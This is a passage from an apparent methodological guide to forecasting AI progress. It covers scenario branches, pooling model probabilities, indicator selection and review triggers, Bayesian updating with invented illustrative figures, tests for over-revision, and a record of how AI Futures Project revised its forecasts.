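The choice of method could decide whether the minister funds the retraining scheme, which needs a probability above 20%. The first method gives a probability above that threshold, and the second gives one that falls just short.

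Averaging log odds gives extreme forecasts far more influence than averaging probabilities does. If Model A put the feedback branch at 0.1% instead of 5%, the average of the probabilities would fall only from 25% to about 23%, but the log-odds result would fall from 17.2% to 2.8% before rescaling. That larger drop is reasonable if strong evidence supports Model A's forecast, but if the forecast is overconfident, one source's error has nearly eliminated the branch. Averaging log odds does, however, have an advantage for revision, because evidence that multiplies every source's odds by the same factor multiplies the combined odds by that factor too.

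Averaging the probabilities is the safer choice for the branches. Models A and B disagree about how AI research works, and one of them may be right. The simple average treats each model's weight as the chance that the model is right, so it keeps both possibilities open. If new evidence favours one model, the modeller should also increase that model's weight.

### Reserving probability for "none of these models is right"

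Both models could be wrong. The IPCC's *Special Report on Emissions Scenarios* calls omissions due to lack of knowledge "completeness uncertainties" and says they can't be quantified, even in principle. A modeller therefore can't calculate how much probability to reserve for them, but leaving out the reserve amounts to setting it at zero.

The three branches already cover every possible rise in the Epoch index, so the reserve doesn't need a fourth branch. It covers the chance that the models' reasoning is wrong, and the modeller then has to decide how to divide it among the branches:

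p = (1 − r) × p from the models + r × p if the models are wrong

Here r is the reserve, which is 20% for the illustrative model. If both models are wrong, the assumed chances are 50% for slowdown and 25% for each of the other branches. Slowdown gets a higher chance because most of the shocks the models leave out, such as a war or a financial crash, would reduce growth.

| Branch | From the models (80%) | If the models are wrong (20%) | Starting probability |
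|---|---|---|---|
| Slowdown | 25% | 50% | 0.8 × 25% + 0.2 × 50% = 30% |
| Trend | 50% | 25% | 0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 25% = 45% |
| Feedback | 25% | 25% | 0.8 × 25% + 0.2 × 25% = 25% |

These starting probabilities, like the inputs, are invented for teaching, and they apply to the four years to the end of 2030.

The trend branch is both the most probable and the middle one, so readers can easily mistake it for the model's prediction. Wilkinson and Kupers report that when Shell presented three scenarios, managers were tempted to treat the middle one as their best guess, and that from 1989 Shell usually presented two. In the illustrative model, anyone who plans only for the trend branch has a 55% chance of planning for the wrong one.

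## Choosing indicators and setting triggers

The illustrative model starts with a 30% chance of the slowdown branch, 45% of trend and 25% of feedback. Evidence should change these probabilities only if it is more likely under one branch than another. An indicator is therefore useful to the degree that its expected value differs between branches.

The table applies this rule to three possible observations. Each percentage is the chance of the observation if that branch is true. All the percentages are invented for illustration.

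| Observation | Slowdown | Trend | Feedback | Feedback against trend | Feedback against slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Epoch index gains 20 points or more in a year | 5% | 25% | 60% | 2.4 | 12 |
| A new reasoning benchmark saturates within 18 months | 70% | 85% | 95% | 1.1 | 1.4 |
| An independent body confirms that AI has doubled the pace of AI research | 1% | 10% | 55% | 5.5 | 55 |

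The last two columns are likelihood ratios. In the first row, 60% divided by 5% is 12, so a gain of 20 points is 12 times as likely under feedback as under slowdown.

The second observation hardly helps to choose between the branches, though it would be striking news, especially if experts had expected the benchmark to last for years. It is likely under every branch, because designers often make a new test only a little too hard for the best current models, and even slow progress can then saturate it.

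The benchmark not saturating would be much more informative, because the chance of that is 30% under slowdown and 5% under feedback, a ratio of 6 in favour of slowdown. Newspapers rarely report that AI systems are still failing a test after 18 months, so the modeller has to schedule a check.

A modeller with a simulation can estimate such percentages by counting how often the observation occurs in each branch's runs. Without a simulation, the modeller has to judge them. Either way, the modeller should write them down before the observation, because afterwards it is easy to believe one had expected it all along.

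### Heuer's matrix

Intelligence analysts call this property of evidence diagnosticity. Heuer (1999) built a method around it in *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*, and the chapter *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses* explains it with a medical example. A high temperature is good evidence that a patient is ill but poor evidence of which illness, because many illnesses cause fever.

Analysts usually pick the explanation they find most likely and look for evidence that supports it. They tend to find plenty, and fail to notice that most of it fits the other explanations equally well. In Heuer's method, they draw up a matrix with the hypotheses across the top and the evidence down the side, then take one item of evidence at a time and judge how well it fits each hypothesis. They put items that fit all the hypotheses in a separate list, as a record of what they considered.

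The chapter's example uses invented evidence about whether Iraq would retaliate after the United States bombed its intelligence headquarters in 1993. A public statement by Saddam Hussein had no diagnostic value, because he might say one thing and do the other. More frequent radio broadcasts to Iraqi agents did have value, because they were more likely if Iraq was planning to retaliate. In a model of AI progress, a chief executive's claim that progress is accelerating also has no diagnostic value, because the executive has a commercial reason to make it in every branch of the model.

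The method is meant to counter confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes. According to Dhami et al. (2019), it does so partly by requiring analysts to adjust their beliefs based on how diagnostic or credible the evidence is. In the basic version, analysts mark each cell as consistent or inconsistent and provisionally prefer the hypothesis with the fewest inconsistencies. The chapter describes this ranking as rough, and it would work badly for the three branches because hardly any observation is flatly inconsistent with any of them. Under the chapter's method, analysts can also put a probability in each cell, as in the table above.

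Two other parts of the method are useful for modelling AI development. Analysts can note how easily someone could fake or manipulate each piece of evidence, and the risk of manipulation is a good reason to discount figures that companies publish about themselves. Analysts should also consider merging two hypotheses if little or no evidence distinguishes them. A modeller who cannot name any observation that would separate two branches of the model should probably merge them.

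### Signposts and pathways

A matrix helps compare indicators but doesn't supply them. One way to find candidates is to start from the assumptions behind a plan. RAND's *Assumption-Based Planning* (2002) was written for organisations whose leaders didn't anticipate that an assumption could fail, or forgot they had made it.

James Dewar's *Assumption-Based Planning* sets out a five-step method. Planners first list their assumptions, then pick out those that are both load-bearing (the plan depends on them) and vulnerable (plausible events could break them). For each of these, they choose a signpost, a warning sign that the assumption is weakening. The last two steps are shaping actions, which help keep the assumption true, and hedging actions, which prepare for its failure.

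Suppose a university plans to triple its computer science places by 2032. The plan depends on employers continuing to hire junior programmers, and AI could plausibly change that. A possible signpost is a 20% fall in junior vacancies in a year when senior vacancies hold steady. The university could shape the outcome by agreeing traineeships with local employers, and hedge by letting students switch to another branch of engineering after the first year.

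A signpost is of little use if it appears too late to act on, so Dewar links signposts to warning times. Adaptive policy pathways, a method Dutch researchers developed largely for water management, make the timing explicit. Planners work out the sea level at which a flood defence would become inadequate, which measures could replace it, and how long each would take to build. They then set the trigger at a sea level low enough for the replacement to be ready in time.

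With an exponentially growing quantity, the trigger has to be far below the limit:

trigger = limit / 2^(lead time / doubling time)

Suppose a safety rule works only while the time horizon of AI systems is below one working year (2,000 hours), and agreeing on a new rule takes twelve months. If the horizon doubles every seven months, it grows 3.3-fold in those twelve months, so the trigger for starting talks should be about 610 hours. If it doubles every four months, it grows eightfold, and the trigger should be 250 hours. A planner who can't rule out the faster rate should use the 250-hour trigger.

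### Measuring the value of a question

The Forecasting Research Institute has tested a way of finding indicators through interviews. In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) asked 21 experts and three superforecasters to name events that were at least 10% likely and would greatly change their estimate of the chance that AI will cause human extinction by 2100. Each such event is a branching point in a conditional tree, with a new probability of extinction if the event happens.

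The team turned the suggestions into 75 questions with precise rules for resolution. Eight superforecasters then estimated how likely each event was, and what they would believe about extinction if it did or didn't happen. From these answers the team calculated how much of a person's uncertainty each question could be expected to remove:

uncertainty = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + …)

value of a question = (uncertainty now − average uncertainty after the answer) / uncertainty now

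A value of 100% means that the answer would settle the matter, and 0% means that it would change nothing. The average weights each answer by its probability, so an event that would be decisive but almost certainly won't happen gets a low score.

McCaslin and colleagues compared 13 of their questions with ten of the most popular AI questions on two forecasting websites. Nine of the 13 scored higher than all ten. Among questions that resolve by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative. A question about revenue from deep learning scored 1.68%, while the bet over Ray Kurzweil's prediction that a computer will pass the Turing test scored 0.27%. A question about AI causing large-scale deaths and governments failing to respond effectively had the highest score, 6.34%.

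With only eight raters, some of whose answers were snap judgements, the exact scores deserve little weight. They also record how much people expect to change their minds. Nobody can check whether they really will until the questions start to resolve in 2030. But the measure itself is sound, and it works for the three branches too. Their starting uncertainty is 1.54 bits, and the invented observations score as follows:

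| Observation | Share of the uncertainty it removes |
|---|---|
| Epoch index gains 20 points or more in a year | 10% |
| New reasoning benchmark saturates within 18 months | 3% |
| Independent body confirms doubled pace of research | 14% |

Most of the benchmark's 3% comes from the chance that it does not saturate. An event with probabilities of 0.01%, 0.1% and 1% under the three branches would have a likelihood ratio of 100 between feedback and slowdown, higher than any in the first table. It would still score only 0.2%, because it would almost never happen. A modeller with limited time should spend little of it watching for such events.

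People who disagree about AI also disagree about which questions matter. In the interview study, experts tended to value questions about advanced capabilities and about whether developers had made AI safe, while superforecasters preferred questions about concrete harms. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, from the same institute, describes a similar split. Sceptics were seldom persuaded by theoretical arguments but would revise their views after real demonstrations of dangerous abilities. A set of indicators for readers with different views needs to include some that each side has accepted in advance.

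### A working set of ten indicators

Sarma and colleagues group the indicators they recommend into five domains, each tied to a disagreement about the future of AI.

| Domain | What to monitor | Disagreement it bears on |
|---|---|---|
| Fluid intelligence | Scores on reasoning benchmarks designed to test generalisation instead of memory | Whether current methods are sufficient |
| Automation of AI research | Share of research and engineering tasks that AI largely automates, and its contribution to new research directions | Whether AI could greatly shorten the time to later advances |
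| Economic utility | Productivity at different skill levels, adoption beyond pilot projects, national productivity figures | How long economic change lags behind capability |
| Compute investment | Cost of training runs, and whether capability keeps rising with compute | Whether returns are diminishing |
| Sensitive capabilities | Results of tests relevant to national security | Whether knowledge is turning into operational ability |

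This is a good list of subjects, but it has no thresholds, and some of the indicators are less diagnostic than they look. Reasoning benchmarks have the weakness described in the second observation above. The share of research that AI automates may also rise without any acceleration because, as Sarma and colleagues point out, more automation may be needed just to keep progress at its current pace. The measured speed of research is therefore a better indicator. Sensitive capabilities matter greatly for security policy, but they would probably advance in all three branches.

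The list below includes only indicators that help distinguish the branches or test a major assumption. The thresholds are starting proposals, and a modeller should check them against the latest data before adopting them.

| Indicator | Source and frequency | Review for faster progress if | Review for slower progress if | Assumption it tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in the best Epoch index score over 12 months | Epoch AI, quarterly | 20 points or more | Less than 10 points | Capability keeps growing at about its recent rate |
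| Doubling time of the 80% time horizon | METR, at each update | Under 3 months | Over 6 months | Gains in the index carry over to long tasks |
| Speed-up of AI research caused by AI alone | Independent assessors, yearly | At least twofold at two leading companies | No higher than a year earlier | AI helps research without transforming its pace |
| Self-improvement by AI agents | Experiments that outsiders have repeated, yearly | Two rounds without human help, the second gaining at least as much in no more time | Gains at least halve from one round to the next in every experiment | Self-improvement does not sustain itself |
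| Capital spending by the five largest spenders | Company accounts, quarterly | More than 60% above a year earlier | Below a year earlier | Investors keep paying, but growth slows |
| Cost of a fixed amount of computing, including power | Cloud prices and Epoch AI's chip data, yearly | Falls by half or more | Does not fall | Compute gets cheaper but stays scarce |
| Training compute needed for a given score | Epoch AI, yearly | A new design needs a tenth of what the best transformers of the same date need, and a second group confirms it | Falls by less than half | Transformers keep improving steadily |
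| Revenue of leading AI developers | Audited accounts, quarterly where available | Triples in a year or better | Grows by less than half in a year | Customers will pay for further growth |
| Share of EU businesses that use AI | Eurostat, yearly | Rises by 12 points or more | Rises by less than 4 points while still below 50% | Adoption follows an S-curve with a high ceiling |
| Government control of AI development | Laws, treaties and budgets, monthly | The American or Chinese government starts a training run larger than any company's | Both countries cap training runs, or two of the three leading developers stop their largest runs for three months | Governments neither race nor apply the brakes |

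Four of the rows set thresholds for the events that Realistic Futures of AI says could invalidate its baseline. The first is an architectural jump. Epoch AI estimates that efficiency improves sixfold a year. At that rate, a design that needs a tenth as much compute as its contemporaries would deliver about 15 months of ordinary progress at once.

The baseline also lists cheap, effectively unlimited compute powered by fusion or thorium reactors. The working set includes the cost of computing instead of reactor progress, because cheap electricity alone would not make chips cheap.

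A threshold for self-improving agents is harder to define. The baseline cites Google DeepMind's argument that a digital researcher may think up ideas at superhuman speed but must still test new chips, drugs or physical theories at the speed of the real world. Self-improvement could then be fast without compounding. A single impressive result can't show whether it is compounding, so the threshold requires a second round of self-improvement that is as productive as the first and takes no longer.

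The last events on the baseline's list are a global breakthrough in coordination on AI safety, an arms race and a major collapse of governance. The final row covers the first two only in part, through what governments do about training runs. It omits the third because a collapse is hard to define. The baseline also suggests watching for companies to drop the prefix "AI" from product names, as they once dropped "e-". But that would be a late sign of adoption under any branch, and Eurostat's figures are easier to track.

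The wording of the research row already matters. Lifland and colleagues attributed a 1.7-fold speed-up at Anthropic to AI alone, but that effect is too small to meet the threshold and covers too few companies. If the row had read only "AI research speeds up about twofold", two careful readers could have disagreed about whether the trigger had been met.

### False alarms and missed changes

A trigger can fire when nothing important has changed, or fail to fire when something has. Lowering the threshold makes missed changes rarer and false alarms more common. Requiring two consecutive readings above the threshold has the opposite effect.

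Take the rise of 20 points in the Epoch index as a test for the feedback branch, with one reading a year for four years. If the readings are independent within each branch, the chance of an alarm at some point is:

| Rule | Slowdown | Trend | Feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reading of 20 points or more | 19% | 68% | 97% |
| Two such readings in a row | 1% | 16% | 65% |

The first rule would probably raise a false alarm in the trend branch. The second cuts that risk from 68% to 16%, but it misses about a third of the cases in which feedback is really under way, and even when it works it takes at least a year longer. (Independence is only an approximation. By definition the index rises by more than 20 points a year on average in the feedback branch, so at least one reading must reach that level.)

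The choice depends on how much harm each error does. With the starting probabilities of the three branches, requiring two readings is the better rule only if a missed change does less than about 3.6 times as much harm as a false alarm. One reading is enough if an alarm only leads to a two-day review, but the planner should want much stronger evidence if an alarm automatically cancels a power station.

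When a modeller checks a 12-month rise every quarter, two consecutive readings share nine months of data, so one freak result can produce both. Readings from separate periods, such as two six-month rises of 10 points each, give better confirmation, although measurement error is larger relative to these shorter-term rises.

Using more indicators raises the chance of a false alarm. If each of ten independent indicators has a 5% chance of a false alarm in a given year, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. A modeller can reduce this by joining two different indicators with "and" in some triggers, although joining them with "or" would catch more real changes. The experts interviewed by McCaslin and colleagues combined separate themes in ten questions on AI safety, and eight of those questions used "and". For the feedback branch, a fast rise in the Epoch index together with a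 confirmed speed-up of research would be much more convincing than either alone.

### A trigger for review, not for action

Sarma and colleagues warn against treating their indicators as "trip wires" that automatically set off a response. They note that AI systems have already passed professional examinations, saturated benchmarks meant to stay difficult and gained users very quickly, yet no single milestone led to a dramatic change of policy. They think that thresholds are hard to specify in advance, that people will dispute their significance when they are reached, and that the right response depends on circumstances nobody can fully foresee.

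These are good reasons not to automate the response, but weaker reasons to do without thresholds, and the same review recommends explicit triggers for reassessment. The history it describes can even support using thresholds, because people can easily be impressed by a result and carry on as before if nobody has agreed beforehand that it requires a reassessment.

A trigger can oblige the modeller to hold a review without dictating its result. Heuer's chapter takes the same view of its own method: "You, not the matrix, must make the decision." For the illustrative model, the rule could be:

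1. When an indicator crosses its threshold, the modeller starts a review within 14 days and finishes it within 30.
2. The reviewers first check the measurement, including any change in the tasks or the edition of the index.
3. They look up the probabilities that the modeller wrote down for this observation under each branch. They may change them, but they have to record the reason.
4. They publish the branch probabilities before and after the review. "No change" is an acceptable result if they explain it.
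5. Someone who did not set the original probabilities takes part.

Reviewers can still explain away an unwelcome result, but the rule leaves a written record, and three explanations of the same kind in a row will be hard to overlook. A planner who wants more protection can attach a small, reversible action to the trigger, such as signing no new long-term contracts until the review is finished.

The response to a review also depends on the decision being made. Sarma and colleagues recommend basing security measures on AI systems' demonstrated capabilities, even before deployment, and labour-market measures on visible economic effects. They would continue support for research and infrastructure whatever the forecast. The same indicator reading could therefore lead a security agency to act at once and an employment ministry to wait for job figures, though the ministry should prepare the necessary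 programmes in advance.

A model also needs reviews on fixed dates, at least every six months, because some important evidence is that something didn't happen. If METR stops publishing time horizons, or a year passes without any independent assessment of research speed, no threshold in the table is crossed. Sarma and colleagues consider even annual reviews too slow if major advances arrive in the late 2020s.

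## Working out how far to revise

A review of the illustrative model has to end with new probabilities for its three branches. The modeller has already written down how likely each observation would be under each branch, and Bayes' rule combines those likelihoods with the old probabilities:

P(branch given the observation) = P(branch) × P(observation under that branch) / P(observation)

The denominator is the sum of the numerators for all the branches, and dividing by it makes the new probabilities add up to 1. Suppose the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index gains 20 points or more in a year:

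| Branch | Before | Likelihood of the gain | Product | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slowdown | 30% | 5% | 0.0150 | 5% |
| Trend | 45% | 25% | 0.1125 | 41% |
| Feedback | 25% | 60% | 0.1500 | 54% |
| Total | 100% | | 0.2775 | 100% |

Feedback becomes the most probable branch, but trend stays close behind because it started with a large lead. With the other observations in the set, feedback rises only from 25% to 29% if a new reasoning benchmark saturates within 18 months, but to 74% if an independent body confirms that AI has doubled the pace of AI research.

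Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021), in *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, found in an experiment and in data from betting and financial markets that people overreact to weak signals and underreact to strong ones. AI news supplies weak signals every week, so a modeller who revises by intuition instead of calculation will probably revise too much in response to most of them and too little in response to the rare strong signal.

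### When the measurement may be wrong

The calculation above takes the 20-point gain at face value. Suppose the modeller sees a 20% chance that the reading is uninformative, perhaps because test questions leaked into the training data. An uninformative reading would show a gain this large with a probability of 0.3, whichever branch is true. The likelihood under each branch becomes a mixture:

adjusted likelihood = 0.8 × original likelihood + 0.2 × 0.3

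The likelihoods change from 5% to 10% for slowdown, from 25% to 26% for trend and from 60% to 54% for feedback. The revised probabilities are 11% for slowdown, 41% for trend and 48% for feedback. The doubt mainly raises the probability of slowdown, because it cuts the likelihood ratio of feedback against slowdown from 12 to 5.4.

A more surprising reading deserves more doubt. Suppose the reading is a gain of 40 points in a year, with invented likelihoods of 0.1%, 0.5% and 4% under the three branches and 3% if the measurement is faulty and therefore uninformative. The reading raises the chance of a faulty measurement from 20% to 37%, because such a gain is more likely under a fault than under two of the three branches. The probability of the feedback branch rises to 59%, compared with 80% if the modeller trusted the reading completely.

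The size of the discount should be based on what is known about the measurement. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) estimates several of the errors in time horizons. Fitting other reasonable curves lowers recent models' 50% horizons by up to 35%. Leaving out the tasks that METR has made public lowers the figure for Claude Opus 4.6 by 40%, from almost 12 hours to just over seven. At a doubling time of four months, that drop equals about three months of progress.

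The human times are also noisy. METR estimates that 80% of individual attempts fall within a factor of about three of a task's true length, and that 80% of researchers' estimates fall within a factor of four. The longest tasks are probably shorter than listed, because extreme values in noisy data tend to be exaggerated. Correcting for this might lower the leading horizons by about 30%, but METR cannot rule out anything from no reduction to 60%. It still considers the choice of tasks a larger source of uncertainty than any of these.

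### Counting the same evidence twice

Suppose a second organisation publishes an index built from the same benchmarks, and it also shows a large gain. A modeller who treats the two indices as independent multiplies by the same likelihoods again. Feedback rises from 54% to 76%, and slowdown falls below 1%, although the second index has added almost no new evidence.

The correct likelihood for the second reading is its probability given both the branch and the first reading. Once the Epoch index has jumped, an index based on the same tests will probably jump too, whichever branch is true. If the probability of this second jump is 85% under slowdown, 90% under trend and 95% under feedback (again invented figures), the probability of feedback rises only from 54% to 56%.

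It is often hard to estimate such conditional probabilities for every pair of indicators. A simpler method is to sort the evidence by its source or cause before multiplying anything. The ten indicators in the working set fall into these groups:

- Capability: the Epoch index, the time horizon, and the training compute needed for a given score. The last of these partly depends on the index, and *How to game the METR plot* suggests that the time horizon may add little information beyond benchmark accuracy.
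- AI research: the measured speed-up and the experiments on self-improvement.
- Money and hardware: capital spending, revenue and the cost of computing.
- Adoption.
- Government control.

The groups can overlap for a while after a major release. In one week, a new AI model can raise the index, set a record time horizon, get wide press coverage and lead forecasters to bring their dates forward. The modeller should treat all of this as one piece of evidence.

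Within a group, the modeller can use only the most reliable indicator or reduce the weight of each. Some of METR's tasks are close variants of one another, so it divides each task's weight by the square root of the number of tasks in its family. A family of 16 then counts as much as four unrelated tasks. The equivalent for likelihoods is to raise each to the power 1/√n, where n is the number of indicators in the group. With two indicators that have the same likelihoods as the Epoch index, this gives feedback a probability of 64%. That is too high if both are built from the same benchmarks, but reasonable if they share only some of their data.

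Grouping evidence too broadly wastes some of it. An independent assessment of research speed inside AI companies uses largely different data from a benchmark index. If the assessment confirmed that research speed had doubled after the 20-point gain in the index, the modeller could apply both sets of likelihoods in full, and the probability of feedback would reach 88%.

### Four kinds of revision

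Published probabilities can change for four reasons, and each calls for its own procedure.

| Reason | Example | Procedure |
|---|---|---|
| New data | The index gains 20 points in a year | Apply Bayes' rule with the likelihoods written down beforehand |
| Corrected measurement | The gain turns out to be 17 points | Remove the old reading, then apply the corrected one |
| Changed parameter | Yearly gains vary more than the modeller assumed | Give the reason, change the value, and recalculate from the starting probabilities with all the evidence |
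| Changed structure | The doubling time can now change over time | Test the old and new models on the same past data before switching |

Modellers often make the mistake of treating a correction as new data. Suppose the 20-point gain has raised the probability of feedback to 54%, and Epoch AI then corrects the gain to 17 points. The modeller should return to the original probabilities of 30%, 45% and 25% and apply the likelihoods of a gain below 20 points, which are 95%, 75% and 40%. This puts feedback at 14%. Applying the same likelihoods to the revised probabilities would put it at 38%, because the false reading would still count.

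This procedure requires a log that lists each piece of evidence separately. METR keeps a useful one for its time horizons, where the correction of 3 March 2026 has its own entry, separate from the dates when METR added new models.

A modeller needs a reason to change a parameter other than the result the change produces. Suppose older data show that yearly gains fluctuate more than the modeller thought, so that a 20-point gain has a 35% chance under the trend branch instead of 25%. After such a gain, the probability of the feedback branch would be 47% instead of 54%, and the trend branch would be the most likely at 49%. This change is legitimate because the older data support it, but making it only because 54% looks too high would be overruling the evidence.

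One review may involve several of these changes. The reviewers can first correct the old measurements, then change the parameters or the structure, and then add the new data. Recording the probabilities after each step shows how much of the revision comes from the new data. For example, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) lists a switch to METR's enlarged task suite among its reasons for moving its dates earlier, and that switch changed the measurements of models already released. The order of the steps affects how much each one seems to contribute, so it should be the same at every review.

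### When the structure itself is wrong

Bayes' rule cannot reveal that all the branches are wrong, because it always rescales the results to 100%. Suppose an observation had a 1% chance under slowdown, 2% under trend and 4% under feedback. The revised probabilities would be 14%, 41% and 45%, which look unremarkable. But before rescaling, the products add up to only 2.2%, so the whole model considered the observation very unlikely. As the paper *Divisible Updating* notes, the guarantee that Bayesian beliefs will settle on the truth applies to correctly specified models. The modeller should therefore record this total for each observation. (The check works for broad outcomes, such as a gain of more than 20 points, since any exact score is improbable.)

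Repeated misses in one direction are another warning. If a model's medians are right, each outcome is equally likely to fall above or below. The chance that six independent outcomes all fall on the same side is 2 × 0.5⁶, or about 3%. If the model's 80% intervals are also right, the chance that two independent outcomes in a row fall above the top of the interval is 1%. Sarma and colleagues cite an experiment on forecasts of AI benchmark scores from 2021 to 2023, in which both AI experts and superforecasters systematically underestimated progress.

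A modeller can first try changing a parameter value. If one value fits both the old and the new data, the structure can stay. If the value has to move in the same direction after every reading, the structure probably lacks something. Suppose the time horizon first doubles in seven months and each later doubling takes 10% less time, so the next three take 6.3, 5.7 and 5.1 months. A modeller who assumes a constant doubling time will predict the next doubling too late, even after shortening the estimate with every reading, so the model needs a doubling time that can change.

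A fair comparison gives both models the same edition of the data and hides each outcome until they have predicted it. The modeller fits them to the data up to the end of one year, records the probability each gives to the next year's result, and repeats this for later years. In this invented example, the old model starts with odds of 4 to 1 in its favour:

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Product |
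|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 30% | 20% | 10% | 5% | 0.0003 |
| New model | 25% | 25% | 20% | 20% | 0.0025 |

The new model gave the four results 8.3 times as much probability as the old model did, so the odds become about 2 to 1 in its favour. That is enough to give it most of the weight but not to discard the old model. The comparison is also biased towards the new model, because its designer knew how those years had turned out. The modeller should run both for at least another year, on data that neither designer had seen.

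Hiding the outcomes matters because a more complicated model can nearly always fit the past better. METR compared different curves by leaving out one family of tasks at a time and predicting the results on it. The best predictions came from a version in which all AI systems share one slope, which is simpler than METR's own.

Sometimes a modeller can't tell from the data which structure fits best. For models released from 2019 to March 2025, METR found that an exponential trend fitted the time horizons much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, which grows faster than an exponential. But a later reanalysis on LessWrong was titled *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*. If two structures fit about equally well, the modeller should keep both and average their probabilities.

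### Revisions one can foresee

Before the year's index result arrives, the modeller can already calculate both possible revisions. The gain of 20 points has a 27.75% chance and would raise feedback to 54.1%. Without such a gain, feedback would fall to 13.8%. The average, weighted by the chance of each result, is today's probability:

0.2775 × 54.1% + 0.7225 × 13.8% = 25%

This holds for any evidence, as long as the modeller uses Bayes' rule and the same likelihoods throughout. Mathematicians call a sequence with this property a martingale. If the modeller can foresee a revision, then, they should make it now. Someone who gives feedback a probability of 25% but expects that probability to average 40% after the next round of models has evidence they haven't used yet, and should already be at 40%.

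The direction of the next revision can still be predictable. In the example, the estimate of feedback has a 72% chance of falling, but the likely fall is small and the unlikely rise is large, so a run of small falls is not a sign of a mistake. A run of revisions to earlier dates doesn't prove that a forecaster was careless either, since each piece of news may have been a surprise. But a forecaster who expects the next revision, on average, to bring the date forward should move it earlier now.

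New evidence should also reduce uncertainty on average, though a particular piece of evidence may increase it. A reader asked AI Futures Project whether a year of data would make its date for the Automated Coder less uncertain. It replied that the data should do so "in expectation", but that the uncertainty could easily grow, especially if the milestone began to look further away.

### Testing for too much movement

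This link between revision and uncertainty makes it possible to check a forecaster without knowing what the right probabilities were. Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, define two quantities for a probability p:

movement = sum of the squared changes in p

uncertainty = p × (1 − p)

They prove that, for anyone who follows Bayes' rule, expected movement equals the expected fall in uncertainty. The feedback branch, which starts with an uncertainty of 0.1875, shows how this works:

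| Result | Chance | Feedback afterwards | Movement | Fall in uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gain of 20 points or more | 27.75% | 54.1% | 0.084 | −0.061 |
| Smaller gain | 72.25% | 13.8% | 0.012 | 0.068 |
| Weighted average | | 25% | 0.032 | 0.032 |

To run the test, the modeller adds up the movement in many forecasts and divides it by the total fall in uncertainty. The ratio should be close to 1, and a ratio of 1.2 means the forecasts moved 20% too much. Augenblick and Rabin recommend the test only if the total movement is at least 3. A forecast that starts at 50% and resolves contributes 0.25 on average, so the test needs about 12 such forecasts. The three branches alone don't provide enough data, but the model's interim forecasts can.

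A single forecast can fail a test for excessive revision only if it moves a great deal. If movement is the sum of squared changes in probability, a Bayesian who starts at 50% has less than a 5% chance of total movement above 2.07. Thirteen swings between 30% and 70%, each adding 0.16, would exceed that.

Augenblick and Rabin applied the test to 3,408 people who forecast 291 geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014. The ratio was 1.20, meaning that the forecasters moved too much. Random errors in reporting would have to be implausibly large to explain this. People who moved too much in the first half of a year tended to do so again in the second, which suggests a personal habit. The forecasters were paid for taking part but not for accuracy, so people with more at stake might do better. An algorithm's estimates of the chance of winning a baseball game moved slightly too little, with a ratio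 of 0.93. Prices on the betting exchange Betfair came close to the ideal of 1, at 1.05.

One cause of excess movement is base-rate neglect, which means giving too little weight to the old probability. In simulations by Augenblick and Rabin, even a small amount of neglect produced a ratio of 1.14, and a larger amount produced 2.44. *Base-Rate Neglect* (Benjamin, Bodoh-Creed and Rabin, 2019) shows that the beliefs of someone with this bias follow the most recent signals and never settle, as happens to a model revised to follow the headlines. Such a person may even become less confident after supporting evidence. For example, someone might be 90% sure of a claim, which means odds of 9 to 1, but underweight that belief enough to start from 3 to 1. Evidence with a likelihood ratio of 1.5 then brings the odds to only 4.5 to 1, or 82%.

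The other obvious cause is overreaction, in which the likelihoods differ too much between branches. A modeller whose ratio is well above 1 should check first whether each revision started from the last published probabilities, and then whether the likelihoods were too far apart. A ratio of 1 doesn't show that the forecasts are accurate, because someone who consistently applies Bayes' rule to a wrong model can also pass the test.

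### Fixed dates or events

In practice, the timing of reviews affects which evidence the modeller notices. In principle, it makes no difference to the final probabilities, because applying ten pieces of evidence one by one gives the same result as applying them all at once in December.

Suppose the Epoch index gains 20 points in one year and less in each of the next three. A modeller who revises only after the large gain still puts the probability of feedback at 54% at the end. Revising after each of the other three years as well would lower it to 14%, if the yearly readings are independent within each branch. Each skipped revision would have lowered the probability, so the error grows with time.

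Fixed dates avoid this bias, but the model can be out of date between them. With reviews every six months, new evidence goes unused for three months on average, a delay that could matter in the feedback branch. Scheduled reviews can also run late. AI Futures Project tentatively planned quarterly updates, but its second-quarter update for 2026 was late, partly because the group was busy publishing *AI 2040: Plan A*.

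Events come at awkward intervals because companies decide when to release models and evaluators need time to test them. METR takes at least one to two weeks to measure a time horizon. Between November 2025 and May 2026, it added results on eight dates, three of them in February. A full revision after each would have been a lot of work for a few closely related measurements.

The illustrative model therefore needs both its six-monthly reviews and its triggers. At a scheduled review, the modeller applies a likelihood for each group of indicators, including any group in which nothing happened. In a triggered review, the modeller uses only the evidence that set it off, and logs that evidence as used so that nobody counts it again at the next scheduled review.

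## How one published forecast was revised, 2025 to 2026

The AI Futures Project revised its forecast four times between April 2025 and November 2026, once towards later dates and then three times towards earlier ones. It published its reasons each time, so outsiders can trace the changes to new data, corrected measurements, or changes in the model's parameters or structure.

The dates refer to more than one milestone. An Automated Coder replaces a company's programmers, while a Superhuman AI Researcher also replaces its researchers and so normally arrives later. The April 2025 forecasts were for a "superhuman coder", which the group compares directly with the Automated Coder.

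| Update | Forecaster | Milestone | Median before | Median after | Main reasons given | Kind of change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Lifland | Superhuman coder, then Automated Coder | 2030 | Mid-2032 | Better modelling of how AI speeds up research | Structure |
| April 2026 | Kokotajlo | Automated Coder | Late 2029 | Mid-2028 | New METR suite, new models, faster doubling, lower required horizon | Measurement, data, parameters |
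| April 2026 | Lifland | Automated Coder | Early 2032 | Mid-2030 | The same, except the required horizon | Measurement, data, parameters |
| August 2026 | Kokotajlo | Automated Coder | Mid-2028 | November 2027 | Uplift and revenue as new anchors, small parameter changes | Structure, parameters |
| August 2026 | Lifland | Automated Coder | Mid-2030 | January 2030 | The same | Structure, parameters |
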